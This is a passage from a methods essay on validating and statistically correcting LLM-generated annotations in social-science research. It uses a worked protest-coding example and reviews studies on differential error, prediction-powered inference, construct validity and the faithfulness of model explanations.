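| **Reports** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Protests, according to the coders** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Protests the model finds** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **False alarms** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Reports the model labels "protest"** | 50 (10%) | 20 (4%) | 70 (7%) |
| **Accuracy** | 96% | 90% | 93% |

The true rate is 10 per cent in both regions, but the rate from the model's labels is 10 per cent in the north and 4 per cent in the south. This gap would be highly significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.0002). If the incumbent lost votes in the north, the researcher would probably attribute the loss to the protests. The northern figure is right only because 10 false alarms happen to offset 10 misses.

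If the model had found 25 protests in each region, its estimate would have been 7 per cent in both, and she would have seen no gap. The confusion matrix for all 1,000 reports would be the same, so no score calculated from it can distinguish the two situations.

*Differential error* is labelling error whose rate or direction varies with another variable in the study, here the region. Its effect follows from a short formula. If p is the true share of protests in a region, R is the model's recall there and F is the share of other reports that it wrongly flags, the model reports a share of

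q = R·p + F·(1 − p)

When R and F are the same in both regions, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by R − F. For her model, R − F is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, so a true gap of 10 points would look like about 5, and two equal rates would still look equal. When R or F differs between the regions, the reported rates can show a gap that doesn't exist or reverse one that does.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, analyse the same problem in regressions. If the errors are correlated with a variable in the regression, the coefficient is biased however small the average error. This bias is limited for yes-or-no labels, so Camuffo and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this result that even a model with 95 per cent accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias". If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and the two regions have equal numbers of reports, the gap between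 the regions can be off by at most 10 points. But protests make up only 10 per cent of her reports, so an error of that size could still hide a real difference.

### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found differential error in a real study. The data were 2,407 open-ended interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts in Cox's Bazar, about what parents hoped for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, and the comparison covers 19 of their codes. Some codes differ subtly. For example, a wish for the child to become a doctor counts as an ambition, while a wish for the child to live with dignity counts as an aspiration.

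Three LLMs coded machine translations of the interviews. For each code, the prompt contained a definition and four worked examples with reasons. Ashwin and colleagues also trained small supervised models, one per code, on the sociologists' labels. They then took each model's errors and regressed them on characteristics of the family, such as refugee status, the parent's education, household income and the sex of the eldest child. If these characteristics jointly predict the errors, the errors are biased. The last column counts the codes that failed this test at the 5 per cent level:

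| | Average F1 | Accuracy | Codes with biased errors, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT (GPT-3.5)** | 0.41 | 91% | 10 |
| **Llama 2** | 0.29 | 85% | 8 |
| **Llama 2, chat version** | 0.27 | 85% | 8 |
| **Supervised models** | 0.54 | 97% | 1 |

With 19 tests, about one code would fail by chance. Four of ChatGPT's ten failures had p-values below one in a million, so chance does not explain them. A researcher who looked only at ChatGPT's accuracy, which was 91 per cent, would have found it reassuring.

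The errors changed some of the results. For low educational ambition, the sociologists' labels gave a positive and significant coefficient on refugee status, meaning that the code was more common in interviews with refugees. ChatGPT's labels gave a negative coefficient that was not significant. The coefficient on having a boy as the eldest child was negative and not significant with the sociologists' labels, but positive and significant with ChatGPT's. A researcher using ChatGPT would have missed a difference between refugees and hosts, and reported a difference between boys and girls that the expert labels didn't support.

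The errors also distorted simple counts. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels but about 3 times as common in ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT overused both codes, the secular one far more.

Ashwin and colleagues conclude that a researcher who needs expert labels anyway, to check an LLM for bias, should probably use them to train a small model instead. Their evidence is fairly good but dated, since all three LLMs are from 2023 or earlier and have long been overtaken. Also, only 200 of the 667 interviews in the bias tests were held out from training, so some of the supervised models' errors may come from interviews they had learned from, which would make them look better than they are. According to Pita, the later journal version tested four LLMs, and the best still made biased errors on ten of the 19 codes. Pita suspects that the LLM was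 responding to features of the text that vary with refugee status or the child's sex, but nobody has identified which features.

The political scientist can run the same test by regressing the model's errors in her audit sample on region, year, newspaper and anything else in her analysis. A failure is informative, but a pass is only weak evidence that the errors are unrelated to these variables, because an audit sample is small and an archive is large. Suppose the model's recall is 0.55 in the north and 0.45 in the south. With 50 protests from each region in the audit, this difference is only one standard error, so she would usually miss it. In an archive with 50,000 reports per region, the same difference in recall would lead the model to label about 7.5 per cent of northern reports as protests and 6.5 per cent of southern ones. That gap is six standard errors, so she would publish a highly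 significant regional difference caused by model errors that her test had missed.

### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tried to measure how often an LLM's labels lead to a different conclusion from human ones. The title alludes to "p-hacking", the practice of trying analyses until one is significant. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 LLMs label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, they tested whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

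They ran every test twice, once with human labels and once with an LLM's, and treated the human result as correct:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finds a difference where human labels show none** | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| **Misses a difference that human labels show** | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| **Finds such a difference in the wrong direction** | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| **Overall risk of a wrong conclusion** | 31% | 50% | 53% |

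GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models and Llama-3.2-1B the highest. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rows above it, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong.

The first row is the most worrying for the political scientist. Random labels seldom produce a false difference because their errors are unrelated to the groups. GPT-4o produced false differences three times as often, which suggests that many of its errors were differential. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41 per cent on average.

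Some of the 31 per cent reflects how Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the LLM's labels give 0.06, the LLM's conclusion counts as wrong, though the two results hardly differ. Replacing one careful coder with another would also change the conclusion in some borderline cases. They report, however, that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. They also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

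They then used a regression to see what predicts a wrong conclusion:

| | Share of the explained variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether a significant difference was found** | 56.6% | 8.7% |
| **The task** | 20.8% | 3.2% |
| **Distance from the significance threshold** | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| **The model's F1 on the task** | 7.7% | 1.2% |
| **Prompt style (worked examples, amount of detail)** | 0.1% | 0.02% |

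Baumann and colleagues report the figures in the middle column. The last column multiplies them by 15.4 per cent, the share of the variance that the regression explained. Because that share is so small, none of these factors is much help in predicting whether a particular conclusion will be wrong. Prompts may still matter despite their tiny share, because a better prompt can raise F1, and the regression then counts the gain under F1.

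A high F1 score did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, a combination of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was also not significantly correlated with how well the human coders agreed, so a researcher can't assume that a task is safe to give to a model because people find it easy.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models did better, though with diminishing returns: Llama's risk was 37 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 32 per cent with 70 billion. The best models of 2026 are much stronger, so the 31 per cent rate may not apply to them.

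A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it, because at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real difference. This isn't surprising after about a hundred attempts, but the figure was still 70 per cent when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models. They recommend that researchers register the model, prompts and tests in advance and report every combination they tried. The political scientist would therefore run her regression on the labels from each of her reworded prompts and report all the coefficients. If the coefficients disagree, her finding depends on how the prompt is worded, but even if they agree, the prompts may share the same regional error.

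### Correcting a proportion

She can do better than look for bias, because her hand-labelled sample also lets her subtract it. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in three steps. Suppose she wants to know what share of the reports in an archive describe protests:

1. The model labels 10,000 reports and calls 7 per cent of them protests. This figure is precise but biased.
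2. Coders label another 1,000 reports drawn at random from the same archive, and the model labels them too. The coders find 100 protests and the model reports 70, so the model undercounts by 3 points.
3. She adds the 3 points to the 7 per cent and gets 10 per cent.

As a formula, with f(x) for the model's label on a text (1 for "protest", 0 otherwise) and y for the coder's, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x_i) + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f(x_j))

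The first sum runs over the N = 10,000 reports without hand labels and the second over the n = 1,000 with them. Its margin of error has a part for each sum:

1.96 × √(Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n)

The first variance is 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.065. In the hand-labelled sample, y − f is 1 for the 50 misses, −1 for the 20 false alarms and 0 for everything else, so its variance is 0.07 − 0.03², or about 0.069. The margin is therefore

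1.96 × √(0.065/10,000 + 0.069/1,000) ≈ 0.017

The estimate is 10 per cent, plus or minus 1.7 points. With only the 1,000 hand labels, she would have got 10 per cent, plus or minus 1.9 points, so the model's 10,000 labels narrowed the margin of error by only 0.2 points.

More model labels wouldn't help much. Even with 100,000, the margin would still be 1.6 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the hand-labelled sample. A better model would help more. If it disagreed with the coders on only 2 per cent of reports, split evenly between misses and false alarms, the margin would fall to 1.1 points, and she would need about 3,100 hand labels to match that without the model. If it disagreed on 15 per cent, split the same way, the margin would be 2.5 points, which is worse than not using the model. If the model never labelled a report "protest", she would get exactly the same estimate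 and margin as from the hand labels alone.

Later versions avoid the loss of precision from a bad model by giving its labels less weight. For the political scientist's model, the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 1.6 points. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using the LLM's probabilities also improves precision. If the model gives a report a 0.45 probability of being a protest, the report counts as 0.45 instead of 0, which preserves more information.

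The correction works even if the classifier's errors are badly biased. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that the correction's validity depends on how the researcher draws the hand-labelled sample, not on any assumption about how the classifier errs. The paper also proposes an alternative that estimates the classifier's error rates from repeated judgements. This method can sometimes do without hand labels, but it can fail if its statistical model of the errors is wrong.

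Ludwig and colleagues show that their correction approaches the right answer as the number of texts grows, provided that the researcher chooses the hand-labelled texts at random. If the coders skip the older scans or the longest articles, the correction doesn't account for the model's errors on them.

### Correcting a comparison

Her hypothesis is about differences between regions, so a single correction isn't enough. If she adds 3 points to both regions' figures, she gets 13 per cent in the north and 7 per cent in the south, and the false gap of 6 points remains. She has to measure the error separately in each region.

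Ludwig and colleagues give a simple way to do this for any variable. They regress the model's labels on the variable in the large sample, regress the model's errors on the same variable in the hand-labelled sample, and subtract the second coefficient from the first. Suppose the variable is 1 for the north and 0 for the south, and the model errs at the same rates in the archive as in the audit. The first regression gives 10 − 4 = 6 points. The model's net error is 0 in the north and −6 points in the south, so the second regression gives 0 − (−6) = 6 points. The corrected gap is 6 − 6 = 0, which is the true gap.

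*Design-based supervised learning*, the method that Halterman and Keith used in their simulation, applies the correction text by text. Egami and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It replaces each label with

ỹ = f(x) + (r/π)(y − f(x))

where r is 1 if a coder labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for coding. Texts without a hand label keep the model's label. If she codes a tenth of her archive, π is 0.1, so a protest that the model missed gets the value 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10, and a false alarm gets 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. These values are absurd for a single report, but they average out correctly. Each error that the coders caught stands in for about ten in the archive, nine of which nobody checked.

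Suppose the archive has 5,000 reports from each region, and the model labels 500 of the northern and 200 of the southern ones "protest". Her 1,000 hand labels reveal the model errors shown in the regional table. In the north, 10 misses and 10 false alarms cancel, so the total stays at 500. In the south, there are 40 misses and 10 false alarms. Each hand-labelled report represents 10 in the archive, so the correction adds 10 × (40 − 10) = 300 and raises the total to 500. The corrected share of protest reports is 10 per cent in both regions, and she can use the new values as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

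Dividing by π also lets her use a stratified audit sample, as long as she knows each report's probability of selection and none is zero. Hand-labelling only the reports on which the model was least confident doesn't meet this condition, because the other reports have no chance of being selected.

Her real regression is harder to correct because protests are the explanatory variable and votes are the outcome. A missed protest then distorts both groups, since it moves from the group with protests to the group without them. Regression also squares the explanatory variable, which would turn a new value of 10 into 100, so she can't simply insert the new values. The correction has to go into the equations that produce the coefficients. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* describes prediction-powered inference this way, as an extra term in the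 loss function that the regression minimizes. Software packages exist for these methods, so she doesn't have to derive the term herself.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which deals with this kind of regression, also recommends that she measure the errors within each group she compares, both among the texts that the model labelled "protest" and among those it didn't. It further recommends that her coders not know the outcome while they label. A coder who knows that the incumbent collapsed in a region may be more inclined to see a protest there, which would introduce the bias she is trying to remove into her coders' labels.

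### What the correction costs

The margin of error is often wide once it accounts for the classifier's mistakes. With 1,000 hand labels and 10,000 model labels, the corrected gap between her regions is 0 plus or minus 3.4 points, compared with plus or minus 3.7 points from the hand labels alone. If the true gap were 3 points, she would miss it about six times in ten. She would need around 3,000 hand labels to detect it eight times in ten.

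In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the corrections also raised the share of real differences that went undetected, by up to 60 percentage points. Without correction, mixing hand labels with LLM labels produced a false difference in 30 to 38 per cent of the cases where none existed. Confidence-driven inference, a relative of the methods above that chooses which texts to hand-label by predicting the LLM's errors, reduced this to about the intended 5 per cent with only 100 hand labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially.

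That increase overstates what a researcher gives up. The uncorrected analysis detected more real differences partly because it declared differences so readily, including false ones. A fairer comparison is with an analysis that uses only the hand labels. With 1,000 labels, that analysis gave the best balance between false and missed differences, with an overall risk of about 20 per cent.

In theory, a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the hand labels alone. But the theory applies to large samples, and *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) was written because nobody knew how the methods compare at the sizes researchers use. The datasets Baumann and colleagues used may also have favoured hand labels. They had at most about 10,000 texts per task, and as much as 70 per cent of a dataset could be hand-labelled, so the LLM's labels could add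 little.

The political scientist can check whether the correction helps in her own study by computing the corrected estimate and the estimate from hand labels alone, then comparing their margins of error. If the model's labels differ from her coders' on 2 per cent of reports, the correction is well worth using. If they differ on 7 per cent, she gains almost nothing over the hand labels, and she might do better to label more reports than to improve the prompt.

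### When the human labels are wrong too

As in Halterman and Keith's simulation, all of these corrections move the estimate towards the value that the coders' labels would give, mistakes included. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the formula from the two regions to the human labellers. Suppose her coders recognize 90 per cent of protests and wrongly mark 2 per cent of other reports. With a true rate of 10 per cent, they find

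0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.108

or 10.8 per cent. The corrected estimate will settle on 10.8 however many reports they label. If she knows the coders' error rates from somewhere else, she can reverse the calculation: (0.108 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.10.

An error of 0.8 points is tolerable, but the damage can be greater when the label is the explanatory variable in a regression. Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025), in *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, studied this case with 10,489 television advertisements, which people and LLMs labelled for features such as whether the advertisement tells a story. Two people often disagree about this. Random mistakes in an explanatory variable shrink its coefficient towards zero, so the estimate equals the true coefficient multiplied by the reliability of the labels (here, the share of their variation that reflects the real feature). If the true coefficient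 is 2 and the reliability is 0.7, the estimate from the human labels is 1.4. Correcting an LLM's estimate with those labels moves it towards 1.4 instead of 2, and adding more hand labels brings it closer to 1.4.

In one study, the uncorrected LLM estimates were sometimes closer than the human estimates to a figure adjusted for human unreliability, mostly for features on which people disagreed a lot. The correction is still worth applying, because researchers can't tell from the usual validation scores when it will make an estimate worse.

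Overgoor and colleagues propose having a second person independently label some of the same items. One person's labels can then serve as an *instrument* for the other's: the regression uses only the variation the two sets of labels share, which excludes the errors each person makes separately. This requires their errors to be independent, which they would not be if both coders had learned from the same trainer to overlook the same kind of protest.

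The other remedy is to have an expert check some of the coders' work. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In the political scientist's example, the model's labels give a proportion of 7 per cent. On 1,000 random reports, the coders' proportion is 3.8 points higher than the model's. On a random 200 of those, the expert's proportion is 0.8 points lower than the coders'. The corrected estimate is 7 + 3.8 − 0.8 = 10 per cent. In simulations and in tests based on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10 to 17 per cent lower with this method than with the expert's labels alone, provided that the coders' labels carried some useful information.

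This works only if the expert is right. If she applies a codebook that fails to exclude riots, the two-stage estimate will include them. Where a report supports two readings, she picks only one, so the political scientist should still report bounds for the ambiguous texts.

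## Gathering evidence that the model measures the concept

If the model and the coders make the same mistake, neither an agreement score nor a correction based on the coders' labels will reveal it. To find it, a researcher needs information about the concept from a source other than the model or the coders.

### Speed dates with a known outcome

*Can Large Language Models Detect Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?* (Matz, Peters and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2007, when 187 students at an American university went on four-minute speed dates and then indicated which partners they wanted to exchange contact details with. In 23 per cent of the pairs, both said yes. GPT-4 read the transcripts of 964 dates and rated how likely each pair was to exchange details. Four people rated 500 of the same transcripts, and another 18 watched the dates on video.

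| | Correlation with the real outcome | Correlation with the daters' own ratings of the date |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0.12 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| **People who read the transcripts** | 0.13 | 0.33 on average |
| **People who watched the videos** | 0.31 | 0.46 on average |

GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.21 to 0.35. It therefore agreed with the transcript readers more closely than either matched the outcome. (The people who watched the videos did much better, presumably because they could see the daters.)

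Part of this gap arises because a yes-or-no outcome limits how high a correlation can go. When 23 per cent of the answers are "yes", even normally distributed ratings that ranked every pair correctly would reach a correlation of only about 0.72. Dividing by that limit raises GPT-4's figure to 0.17 and the readers' to 0.18, which is still below their agreement with each other.

The word counts suggest one reason. Matz and colleagues measured 117 features of each transcript, such as how often the daters used positive words. A positive tone correlated with GPT-4's ratings (0.28) and the human ratings (0.19), but barely with the outcome (0.05). Pita says that GPT-4 and the raters also both mistook negations such as "no" and "never" for rejection, although these words weakly predicted a match. But the human ratings hardly varied with negations (−0.06, against −0.29 for GPT-4), so that mistake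 was mostly GPT-4's. Conversation length correlated with the outcome at 0.13, so counting the words would have predicted matches about as well as GPT-4 did.

If "attraction" means how the daters rated their own feelings right after the date, the transcript readers detected it noticeably better than GPT-4 did, and the agreement between the readers and GPT-4 hides this difference. GPT-4 is also an old model, and predicting what two strangers will do is harder than sorting news reports. The study shows that models and coders can share a false cue, but not how often they do.

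### Four checks on the protest labels

Psychologists had this problem long before language models, because they can't observe anxiety directly and compare it with a test score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed testing the scores against a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect a concept such as anxiety to other concepts and to things people can observe. The researcher uses the network to predict how the scores should behave, then checks whether they do.

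Suppose that students with high scores on a test sweat more when told they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores should also predict how badly people think under the threat of an electric shock if it measures anxiety, and which careers they want if it measures ambition. A researcher who finds the first relation and not the second has good grounds for calling it a test of anxiety, though no single result proves it.

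Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, later described two ways for a measure to fail. It can be too narrow and leave out part of the concept, as when a classifier finds marches but misses silent vigils. Or it can be too broad and take in something else, such as riots. Messick distinguished six aspects of construct validity, and the earlier steps of the audit already cover some of them, such as whether the codebook includes everything relevant and whether scores hold up in other settings. The political scientist can turn the rest into four checks:

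| Kind of evidence | Check on the protest labels | Result that should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| **Related measures** | Compare the monthly count in each region with a human rights group's list of demonstrations | The two hardly move together |
| **Neighbouring concepts** | Compare the same counts with a record of riots | The counts follow riots as closely as they follow protests |
| **Predictions from theory** | Compare the weeks before and after a disputed election | The count doesn't rise |
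| **Process** | Change whether the crowd is peaceful and leave the rest of the report alone | The label stays the same |

The second check needs some care because riots and protests often happen in the same months. Suppose her counts correlate with the list of demonstrations at 0.6, and the list correlates with the record of riots at 0.4. If the list is accurate and her labels reflect only protests plus random error, her counts should correlate with riots at about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A correlation of 0.7 would mean that her counts include many riots.

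She can also run this check on single texts. For a study of how safe people feel in their neighbourhood, Desai and colleagues suggest trying the model on comments that are negative about the area but don't mention safety. For her own study, she would use reports of strikes without a public gathering, football crowds and festivals.

The third check must not use her own hypothesis. If she accepts the labels because they show that protests reduce the incumbent's vote, she can't then use them to test that hypothesis. A disputed election is a better choice because hardly anyone doubts that it leads to protests.

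A researcher can't tell from a failed prediction alone what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures of one concept fail to correlate, the fault may lie in either measure or in the theory. For example, the human rights group may have missed protests in the south because it has no members there. A successful prediction can also mislead. If the group compiled its list from the same newspapers she is using, both counts would miss the protests those newspapers ignored.

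A shortcut could also pass the first three checks. The word "rally" will appear more often after a disputed election, and its count will probably correlate fairly well with a list of demonstrations. Only the fourth check tests how the model gets from a report to a label.

### Splitting the concept into questions

Pita argues that this fourth kind of evidence is missing from nearly all work with LLM labels. Messick calls it the *substantive aspect* of validity, and it requires evidence that the process the theory describes is the one that produces the scores. Pita proposes a method for getting it, called *grain calibration*:

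1. List the components that the theory requires for the concept.
2. Turn each component into a yes-or-no question about the text. If a question still demands an inference that the model can't make reliably, split it further.
3. Have the model answer each question and quote the words that justify the answer.
4. Combine the answers by a written rule. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is a logistic regression fitted to human labels, with one weight per question.
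5. Compare the weights with the theory. If an essential question has almost no weight, rewrite it or divide the concept differently, fit the rule again and repeat.

The "grain" is how finely the researcher splits the concept into questions. If the questions are too coarse, answering one of them still requires a difficult inference, and if they are too fine, they are about language rather than the concept.

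Pita's main example is "care", the moral foundation concerned with suffering. It has three questions, and a clinical report of an injury shows why the third is needed. Take these two invented texts:

- **Clinical report:** "The patient, a boy of six, has a fractured wrist and reports severe pain."
- **Condemnation:** "They left a boy of six to scream all night with a broken wrist, and they should be ashamed."

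| Question | Clinical report | Condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the text mention suffering or vulnerability?** | Yes: "severe pain" | Yes: "scream all night" |
| **Is somebody's welfare at stake, and not just a bad feeling?** | Yes: "a fractured wrist" | Yes: "a broken wrist" |
| **Does the writer pass judgement on the suffering?** | No | Yes: "they should be ashamed" |

With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the rule gives the probability of "care" as

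P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁q₁ + b₂q₂ + b₃q₃)))

Here q₁ to q₃ are the answers, b₁ to b₃ are their weights and b₀ is a constant. The theory requires all three answers to be "yes". Compare a rule that respects this with one that depends almost entirely on the vocabulary of suffering (the weights are made up):

| | Rule that fits the theory | Rule that depends on vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | −10 | −2 |
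| **Weight on suffering** | 4 | 4 |
| **Weight on welfare** | 4 | 0.2 |
| **Weight on judgement** | 4 | 0.1 |
| **Probability of "care", clinical report** | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| **Probability of "care", condemnation** | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Newspaper editorials seldom describe an injury without judging it, so in an archive of them the two rules would give nearly the same labels and agree with the coders about equally well. The rules' weights would still differ, and a researcher who read the weights would know that the second rule will fail on hospital records.

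Pita recommends two further checks. The first is to measure the gap in agreement between the rule and an ordinary prompt that asks for the label directly. A large gap suggests that the ordinary prompt relies on something the theory leaves out. The second is to see whether answers to questions the theory treats as separate rise and fall together. If they do, that suggests the researcher has split the concept in the wrong place.

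### How much the weights can prove

The editorials also illustrate a weakness in the method. If almost every text that mentions suffering also judges it, the regression can't separate the effects of the two questions, and it may give the judgement question a weight near zero even when neither the question nor the model is at fault. Before she rewrites anything, the researcher should check that her sample contains texts for which the answers to the two questions differ. Here she would have to add some clinical reports, which can mention suffering without judging it.

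A model can also use a shortcut to answer the questions themselves. For example, it might answer the question about judgement by looking for emotional adjectives. The quotations help because a person can check whether they support the answer, but a model can find a suitable quotation for an answer it reached in some other way.

The three questions don't quite cover the concept either. The last of Pita's four requirements for care is to distinguish it from fairness, loyalty and authority. The welfare question rules out mere disgust or conflict, but it doesn't separate care from these other values. "The firm cheated its injured workers out of their compensation, which is a disgrace" gets a yes on all three questions, though the complaint is at least as much about fairness.

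The weights also come from human labels, so they could reflect a mistake that the model and the coders share. Pita suggests that when the rule and the coders disagree mainly on the questions the theory treats as decisive, the coders may be the ones relying on a surface cue. The paper calls this a hypothesis, and accepting it requires separate reasons to trust the questions.

None of this has been tried in a published study. The paper has no data of its own and leaves the full demonstration, on moral foundations, to later work. As evidence that splitting a task helps, it cites the speed-dating study, where GPT-4 also rated each date on 13 indicators such as humour and flirtation. Together, these ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in real matches as GPT-4's direct prediction did. That is still a small share, since a correlation of 0.12 corresponds to only 1.4 per cent of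 the variation. The comparison also favours the indicators, because the regression fitted their weights to the outcome.

For protests, the political scientist can use a simpler version. Under her codebook, a report belongs in the category only if the gathering is public, is peaceful, has at least 50 people and opposes the national government. She can ask the model whether the report meets each of these four conditions and assign the label herself whenever all four answers are "yes", with no weights to fit. When a label is wrong, she can see which answer caused it.

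However, errors add up across the four questions. If the model answers each question correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all four right for only 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent, of protests. A single prompt might have found more of them. She could keep the single prompt for the archive and use the four questions on a sample, to see which of her conditions the single prompt's labels don't reflect.

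According to Pita, splitting the question would add nothing when classifying a text as positive or negative, because the words usually show which it is. The method also doesn't help with themes that researchers build from the data as they read, because those themes have no theory to split in advance.

### Written justification and generated texts

ValiText, a framework that Birkenmaier, Wagner and Lechner published in 2023, also requires more than agreement with human labels. According to Pita, it distinguishes substantive evidence (whether the measure has a basis in theory), structural evidence (how the model and its output behave) and external evidence (whether the labels match human ones). Substantive evidence is compulsory and involves seven steps, such as reviewing the literature, writing a codebook and defending the choice of data and method.

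Pita objects that all seven steps give reasons why the measurement should work, but none tests whether it does. The political scientist could complete them and have an excellent codebook but a model that doesn't follow it. The objection is fair, but the steps are still worth doing because without the codebook she would have no questions to put to the model.

Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, takes a very different approach, meant for researchers who have no human labels they trust. It is a staff paper in a Federal Reserve series, and its conclusions are Hansen's own. The idea is that if a label captures what a text is like, a model should be able to write similar texts from the label:

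1. The model labels a passage, say as "negative".
2. It writes 100 new passages with that label, on roughly the same subject and in the same style.
3. A second model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that a program can compute how similar two passages are.
4. The label passes if the original resembles the new passages about as much as they resemble each other.

Two other checks accompany this one. In *back-translation*, the model labels the passages it wrote and must return the label it was originally given at least 90 per cent of the time. *Separation* requires passages written for different labels to differ clearly.

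Hansen tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a paragraph from a bank's annual filing. The model labelled the paragraph negative and recognized all 100 of its own negative passages. Their similarity to the original paragraph was 0.623, just above the threshold of 0.620. The model's positive and neutral passages had similarities of 0.58 and 0.60 to the negative ones, so most of the similarity evidently came from the subject and very little from the sentiment.

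The back-translation check is the more informative of the two. When Hansen changed the scale from three labels to five, the model labelled a news item about Bitcoin "mostly negative". It then wrote passages to fit that label, but classified only 7 per cent of them as "mostly negative". This result shows a researcher, before paying any coders, that the model does not apply the label consistently.

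Hansen also compared the method with human labels on two sets of 100 sentences from financial news. On the sentences where people had agreed, 82 per cent of the model's labels passed and 92 per cent matched the human labels. On the harder sentences, 68 per cent passed and 65 per cent matched. Several sentences that people had called neutral passed with a positive or negative label from the model, and Hansen believes these labels captured something the people had missed. That may be so, since some of these sentences plausibly affect share prices. But the labels would pass just as easily if the model consistently applied a different definition of "neutral".

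This is a serious problem for the political scientist. Suppose her model counts riots as protests. When asked to write reports of protests, it will include some riots. It will label them "protest" when it reads them back, and they will look different from its reports of football matches. A real riot with the label "protest" could therefore pass all three checks. Hansen concedes that the method can't detect errors in labelling and writing that offset each other, but considers them highly unlikely. But Hansen also justifies the method by pointing out that an LLM uses one network for both tasks, which is a good reason to expect matching errors.

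The method can show that a model uses a label consistently, but not that it uses the label as the researcher does. Researchers also can't use it where a model refuses to write the texts, as with hate speech.

### What a model's reasons can show

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the label. Asking the model why it chose a label would be easier, but its answer can be plausible without being faithful.

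The speed-dating study shows how hard it is to tell the difference. Matz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its predictions and then sort the explanations into types. One type was non-verbal cues, although GPT-4 had read only transcripts. Many of the explanations mentioned such cues only to say they were missing, but Matz and colleagues think GPT-4 may have drawn on general ideas about romance as well as the transcripts.

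They removed the types that nobody could judge from a transcript, which left the 13 indicators. Twelve correlated with GPT-4's predictions, and they took this as support for its explanations. The support is weak because GPT-4 produced both the indicator ratings and the predictions. If a cheerful conversation raised all the ratings and the prediction, humour and flirtation would correlate with the prediction even if neither had influenced it.

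A researcher can learn more from a bad explanation than from a good one. Pita cites a 2025 study by Beger and colleagues in which models often gave the right answer to abstract reasoning puzzles but, when asked for the rule behind it, gave an unintended one. Scores alone would not have revealed this. If a model labels a report as a protest "because the article mentions a rally", the political scientist should worry that it may not be applying her definition. An explanation such as "because a large crowd gathered peacefully" would show only that the model can repeat her codebook.

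The researcher can test the model's stated reason for a label by editing the detail it cites. Suppose the model labels a report as not a protest, and its stated reason is that the crowd smashed windows. She deletes the mention of smashed windows and runs the report again. If the label doesn't change, that detail didn't decide it, at least not on its own. This is another minimal pair, except that she chooses which detail to edit from the model's explanation.

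Some researchers instead examine the features that a classifier relies on. This is easy in a logistic regression on word counts, because each word has a visible weight, and a large weight on "rally" reveals the shortcut. ValiText includes a step of this kind. Pita objects that a classifier can still combine sensible features wrongly. For example, large weights on "harm" and "suffering" seem sensible in a classifier for care, but that classifier will label the clinical report "care".

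An LLM has no such list of weights, so researchers have to study how its outputs relate to its inputs. Matz and colleagues found that all 117 word features together accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's ratings. They take the rest as a sign that GPT-4 was interpreting how the conversation went. But the unexplained variation could equally include the effects of surface features that were not among the 117, combinations of features that a linear model can't capture, and random variation, since GPT-4's ratings changed somewhat from run to run.

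### Whether equal agreement should earn equal trust

A defender of LLMs can reply that human coders are no more transparent than models, yet researchers have accepted coders' labels for decades because the coders agreed with each other. If a model agrees with a coder as closely as another coder does, it seems unfair to require more evidence for the model's labels.

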